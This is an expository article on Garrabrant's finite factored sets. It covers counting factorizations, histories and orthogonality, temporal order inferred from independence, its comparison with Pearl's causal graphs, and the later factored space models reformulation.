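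The OEIS already had a sequence closely related to Garrabrant's. *A121860* (Jovovic, 2006) gives the sum of n!/(d! · (n/d)!) over all divisors d of n, which is the number of Maia and Méndez's rectangles with two partitions. It begins 1, 2, 2, 8, 2, 122, 2, 1682. When n is a product of two primes, the sum is twice the number of factorizations, because each pair of factors appears in both orders and the discrete partition appears once before and once after the trivial partition. For n = 6, it is 122 = 2 × 61. The relation fails when three factors are possible. For n = 8, half the sum is 841, which omits the 840 factorizations of type 2, 2, 2. A search for Garrabrant's numbers would therefore not have found this entry.

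The concept and the ordered count were already known, and the formula for the unordered count follows easily from Li's theorem. Nobody seems to have published the totals over all types as a sequence before Garrabrant. His use of factorizations to reason about causation was also new, and neither the group theorists nor the combinatorialists had been working toward it.

The two lines of work still seem unaware of each other. *Group Embedding into Wreath Products*, a group theory paper from 2022, repeats the definition with at least two parts per partition and, like Garrabrant, calls the case where the only partition is the discrete one "trivial". In January 2025 the mathematician John Baez started an online discussion, *cartesian decompositions* (Baez 2025), by remarking that few people talk about the number of ways to write a set as a product of two others. He derived n!/(k! · l!) for a product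 of a k-element set and an l-element set by labeling a rectangle of dots. He cited Maia and Méndez, but not Garrabrant or the OEIS entry.

Another participant, Mike Shulman, noticed that Baez's formula fails for the empty set. For example, with k = 0 and l = 5, it gives 0!/(0! · 5!) = 1/120, but a count must be a whole number. Baez replied that he needed the formula only for nonempty sets. Garrabrant's formula has the same limitation, so the 1 at n = 0 in his table has to be justified separately, by showing that the empty set has only its trivial factorization.

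## How to use a factorization in place of a causal graph

From a causal graph we can read off which variables come before others and which are independent of each other. A finite factored set gives the same kind of information about every partition of the set, including those that nobody thought of as variables. Garrabrant gets all of it from the history of a partition, which is the smallest set of factors whose values settle which part an element lies in. The procedure has four steps:

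1. Fix a factorization.
2. Find the history of each partition.
3. Call two partitions orthogonal if their histories share no factor.
4. Call X before Y if Y's history contains all of X's history and at least one more factor.

For example, let the factors of {0, 1, 2, 3} be size (small/large) and parity (even/odd):

| partition | history |
|---|---|
| trivial | no factors |
| small/large | size |
| even/odd | parity |
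| inner/outer | size, parity |
| "is it 0?" | size, parity |
| discrete | size, parity |

Size and parity are orthogonal, and both come before inner/outer. This order differs from the order of coarse and fine. Size comes before inner/outer although neither is finer than the other, and "is it 0?" is coarser than the discrete partition but does not come before it. However, every factor needed to determine a coarser partition is also needed to determine a finer one, so the coarser partition never comes after the finer one.

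The order depends on the factorization. If we choose size and inner/outer as the factors instead, parity needs both of them and comes last.

The definition of a history assumes that there is a single smallest set of factors that settles X, and the proof of this relies on the factorization. Suppose that two sets of factors, C and D, each settle X, and that two elements s and t agree on every factor that C and D share. The chimera function gives an element u that agrees with s on C and with t on all other factors. Then u lies in the same part of X as s, because they agree on C, and in the same part as t, because they agree on D. So s and t lie in the same part of X, which means that the factors C and D share are enough to settle X.

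This fails for the three partitions small/large, even/odd and inner/outer, which together are not a factorization. Inner/outer alone determines whether a number is inner, and so do small/large and even/odd together, but these two sets of partitions have no members in common.

Garrabrant's larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a fixed rule computes a cell's new state from its old state and those of its eight neighbors. The starting grid determines everything that follows, so the set of all possible runs has one yes-or-no factor for each starting cell. The history of a cell after one step is the 3 × 3 block of starting cells around it, and after two steps it is the 5 × 5 block. One cell comes before another if its block is smaller and lies inside the other's. Two cells are orthogonal if their blocks don't overlap. Garrabrant compares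 the blocks to past light cones in physics, the regions from which a signal could have reached a given event.

People also use causal graphs to ask what would change if they set a variable by hand. The chimera function gives the answer for a factor, but there may be no single answer for other partitions. For example, we can make 0 an inner number by changing its size, which gives 2, or its parity, which gives 1. Garrabrant calls a partition "counterfactable" if it equals the common refinement of its history, and the inner/outer partition does not. The ambiguity doesn't matter if nothing we care about depends on which change we make.

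### Orthogonality and independence

We connect histories with statistics by giving each factor its own probability distribution and letting the factors vary independently. The probability of an element is then the product of the probabilities of the parts it lies in. Garrabrant's fundamental theorem is that two partitions are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every distribution of this kind. The theorem also has a conditional form, for partitions that are independent given the value of a third.

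One direction is easy, since partitions that depend on separate independent factors must be independent. For the other direction, Garrabrant writes probabilities as polynomials. In the four-number example, let a be the probability of "small" and b the probability of "even". The outer numbers are 0 and 3, so the probability of "outer" is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Only 0 is both small and outer, which has probability ab. Size and inner/outer are therefore independent only if

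ab = a · (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)),

which simplifies to a(1 − a)(2b − 1) = 0. This is false for most values of a and b, as it should be for two partitions whose histories overlap. The exceptions are when the size is certain and when b is exactly 1/2.

Exceptions like these are always rare. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two variables are independent throughout some open region of the possible distributions, however small, they are independent in every possible distribution. A slight random change to the factors' probabilities will therefore almost always destroy an accidental independence. To infer orthogonality from data, we must assume that the independences we observe are not accidental. Pearl's theory requires a similar assumption, that influences don't happen to cancel exactly.

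### From observed outcomes to a factored set

Looking for a factorization of the set of observed outcomes is too restrictive a way to infer a factored set from data, because the outcomes may hide some of the structure. Suppose that R affects S and S affects T, and that each variable is 0 or 1. At Garrabrant's talk, Filan asked about treating the three variables as three factors of the eight outcomes. That doesn't work, because factors have to be independent and these variables are not.

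Garrabrant instead used a set of 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 elements. Its factors are the value of R, the rule that determines S from R, and the rule that determines T from S. There are four possible rules of each kind, because a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of two inputs. Each element produces one of the eight outcomes, with four elements for each outcome.

A factored set model of the outcomes therefore consists of a factored set and a function from its elements to the outcomes. We can turn any partition of the outcomes into a partition of the factored set by grouping elements whose outcomes lie in the same part. In the example, the history of R has one factor, the history of S has two and the history of T has all three, so the order is R, S, T, as in the graph.

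The function also helps when the number of outcomes is prime. If we toss two coins and record only the number of heads, there are three outcomes, and a set of three elements has only the trivial factorization. But we can take a set of four elements, with one factor for each coin, and map it onto the three outcomes.

Garrabrant collects the observed facts in a list of which partitions are orthogonal and which are not. We can infer that X comes before Y if it does so in every model that satisfies the list. We can't check every model, because we can always make a larger one by adding a factor that the function ignores. We can refute the claim by finding a model in which X doesn't come before Y, but we can't confirm it by search without a limit on the size of the models.

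In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any algorithm could always decide such questions. He suspected that checking models up to some fairly small size would be enough. That search could still take very long, because even a small set can have many factorizations.

### An order from two variables

In simple cases we can avoid the search by reasoning about histories. Let X be 1 with probability 0.3, and let Z independently be 1 with probability 0.2. Let Y = X XOR Z, which is 1 if exactly one of X and Z is 1. In other words, Y is a copy of X with an error rate of 20%. Someone who records only X and Y will find these probabilities:

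| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.70 |
| **X = 1** | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.30 |
| **total** | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1 |

X and Y are correlated, since they are both 1 with probability 0.24, whereas independence would give 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114. A causal graph on X and Y alone therefore needs an arrow (or a hidden common cause), but the arrow can point either way, because both directions reproduce the table exactly. If it runs from X to Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.2 when X is 0 and 0.8 when X is 1. If it runs from Y to X, then X is 1 with probability 0.06/0.62 ≈ 0.10 when Y is 0 and 0.24/0.38 ≈ 0.63 when Y is 1.

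On the bare set of four outcomes, "do X and Y differ?" is a partition like any other, and it is the same partition as Z. From the table, Z is 1 with probability 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.2, and X and Z are both 1 with probability 0.06 = 0.3 × 0.2. So X and Z are independent. Now take any model that fits, and write H(X), H(Y) and H(Z) for the histories:

1. X and Z are independent, so H(X) and H(Z) share no factor.
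2. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in H(X) is in H(Y) or H(Z). None is in H(Z), so all of H(X) is in H(Y).
3. X and Y together determine Z, so by the same argument all of H(Z) is in H(Y).
4. Z is not constant, so H(Z) contains at least one factor. This factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X).

H(Y) therefore contains all of H(X) and something more, which means that X comes before Y. (In the second step, Garrabrant's printed proof has the intersection of H(Y) and H(Z) where it needs their union.)

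The first step assumes that the independence is not accidental. A model with a single factor of four parts can produce any distribution on four outcomes, including this one. In that model X and Z have the same history, and they are independent only because the four probabilities happen to have the right values.

Garrabrant also applies the argument to the colored digits, his variation on Goodman's "grue" puzzle. It implies that digit and color come before "grue", provided that neither is split exactly evenly. He suggests that this gives a formal sense in which digit and color are the more basic concepts.

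Pearl's method can reach much the same conclusion if someone supplies Z as a third variable. X and Z are then like the rain and the sprinkler, and Y is like the wet grass. The advantage of the factored set is that nobody has to think of adding Z. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that already used independence between functions of variables, though only for two binary variables.

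### When the method finds no model

A list of facts can come from a real probability distribution and still have no model, a possibility Vanessa Kosoy asked about at Garrabrant's talk. For example, let X be whether a person is taller than the median and Y whether the person is older than the median. Each is true of half the population, however strongly height and age are correlated. Suppose that 40% of people are above both medians, 40% are below both, 10% are above only the height median, and 10% are above only the age median.

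X and Y then differ for 20% of tall people and 20% of short people, so X is independent of X XOR Y. For the same reason, Y is independent of X XOR Y. We would conclude from the first fact alone that height comes before age, and from the second alone that age comes before height. The two facts together rule out every model. The history of X XOR Y would have to lie within the combined histories of X and Y without sharing a factor with either, so it would be empty, which is impossible because X XOR Y is not constant.

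Garrabrant replies that he has in mind distributions in general position, whose only independences are those the structure forces. This assumption is reasonable when the probabilities arise from some messy process, but poor when people choose the variables to make the probabilities even, for example by splitting data at the median.

The simplest case is two fair coins, where the XOR is independent of each coin. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this is fragile, because one of the two independences disappears if the first coin shows one side 51% of the time. The XOR then becomes correlated with the second coin, not with the first as they write. As in the formula above, whether the XOR is independent of one factor depends on whether the other factor is evenly distributed.

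Garrabrant admits that the theory has no reasonable way to handle the uniform distribution on four elements. He had hoped to use the theory to infer an order among logical statements from the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to them. The gap is a major obstacle to that use because he expected uniform distributions to come up often there.

### Whether "before" means "causes"

Another objection is that "before" may mean only "depends on fewer basic facts". Suppose there are ten envelopes with numbers inside, and consider three stories:

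- Alice looks into three envelopes, and Bob looks into all ten.
- Alice looks into three envelopes and tells Bob what she saw, and Bob then looks into the other seven.
- Bob looks into all ten envelopes and then tells Alice what is in three of them.

If the envelopes are the factors, then in every story the history of what Alice knows has three factors and the history of what Bob knows has ten. Alice's knowledge therefore always comes before Bob's. But in the first story neither affects the other, and in the third Alice learns everything from Bob.

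Garrabrant replied that this pointed to his main disagreement with Pearl, over variable non-realism. What Alice knows carries the same information in all three stories, so in his view it is the same variable. His position is consistent, but it means that the order cannot show who told whom. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the order more cautiously, saying that if the values of the factors become known one after another, X is always determined no later than Y. That is true of the envelopes, since opening all ten includes opening Alice's three. This description supports calling the order a kind of time, but not causation. In his talk, Garrabrant used "causal" and "temporal" interchangeably, though he allowed that there might be more to say about the difference.

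A graph with hidden variables might also serve the same purpose. We could draw each factor as a hidden node and add an arrow from it to every variable whose history contains it. Wentworth suggested at the talk that a factored set most closely resembles a structural equation model, in which each variable is computed from other variables and its own independent random input. Garrabrant agreed that such models have structure he ignores, such as which variable feeds directly into which. He ignores it on purpose, in line with his variable non-realism. He thought drawing graphs was natural for a comparison with Pearl but not useful once one works with factored sets.

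Pearl's approach lets us infer some orders that Garrabrant's does not. Garrabrant attributes this to the extra assumptions that come with a given list of variables. This is an advantage of causal graphs when we have good reason to trust the list.

### Factored space models

By 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues had reformulated the theory as factored space models. Matthias Mayer recast the definitions and found a more elegant proof of the fundamental theorem. Magdalena Wache worked out how the models relate to causal graphs and wrote most of the paper.

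The new version replaces the set of partitions with a product of sets, each with an index such as 1, 2 or 3. Variables are functions on this product, and a history is a set of indices. Orthogonality is called "structural independence". Two variables can now carry the same information under different labels, but they still have the same history and so the same place in the order.

The paper also has a clearer example of what causal graphs cannot represent. Take several numbers, their mean, and a reading that equals the mean plus an independent random error. For instance, the numbers could be the energies of the particles in a gas, whose mean determines the temperature, and the reading could come from a thermometer. Three facts hold:

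- If we know the mean, the reading is independent of the numbers, because it depends on them only through the mean.
- If we know the numbers, the reading is independent of the mean, because the mean can no longer vary.
- If we know neither, the reading is not independent of the numbers and the mean together.

The standard test for independence in a causal graph is d-separation, which checks whether the variables we hold fixed block every relevant path between two others. Under d-separation, the first two independences imply that the reading is independent of the numbers and the mean together. The three facts contradict this, so no causal graph has exactly these independences. The natural graph, with arrows from the numbers to the mean and from the mean to the reading, misses the second independence because holding the numbers fixed does not block the arrow from the mean to the reading.

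A factored space with one factor for the numbers and one for the error avoids this difficulty. Once we know the numbers, the mean is constant, so its history is empty and therefore disjoint from the history of the reading. Once we know the mean, the numbers depend only on the first factor and the reading only on the second.

The paper's main theorem is the conditional form of the fundamental theorem. The paper presents it as a generalization of the classical theorem that two sets of nodes are d-separated exactly when they are independent in every distribution that fits the graph. The new theorem also covers variables that are not nodes, such as the sum of two nodes.

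To relate the two theorems, the paper turns any causal graph into a factored space. Each node gets one factor for every combination of values its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) can have. The chain from R to S to T gets five yes-or-no factors: the value of R, the value S takes if R is 0, the value S takes if R is 1, and two more for T. These again give 2⁵ = 32 elements. Among the nodes, structural independence then agrees with d-separation, and one node comes before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. The paper proves the agreement with d-separation using the classical theorem, although according to the paper a direct proof is possible.

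The paper contributes a class of models, a test for independence and a theorem about the test. It does not give a procedure for finding a model from data, and it is still restricted to finite sets.

On infinite sets, some partitions have no history, and the fundamental theorem can fail. Both problems arise for infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each position. To tell whether a sequence has only finitely many 1s, we can ignore any finite number of positions, but not all of them. There is therefore no smallest set of factors that settles the question, so the corresponding partition has no history. Garrabrant's counterexample to the fundamental theorem uses the questions "are all the digits 0?" and "are all the digits 1?" Both depend on every position, so they should not be orthogonal. But in every distribution where the positions are independent, at least one of the two events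 has probability zero, so the questions are independent.

Garrabrant conjectured in 2021 that the theorem still holds for infinite sets with finitely many factors. He also wanted a theory with infinitely many factors, because it might describe continuous time.
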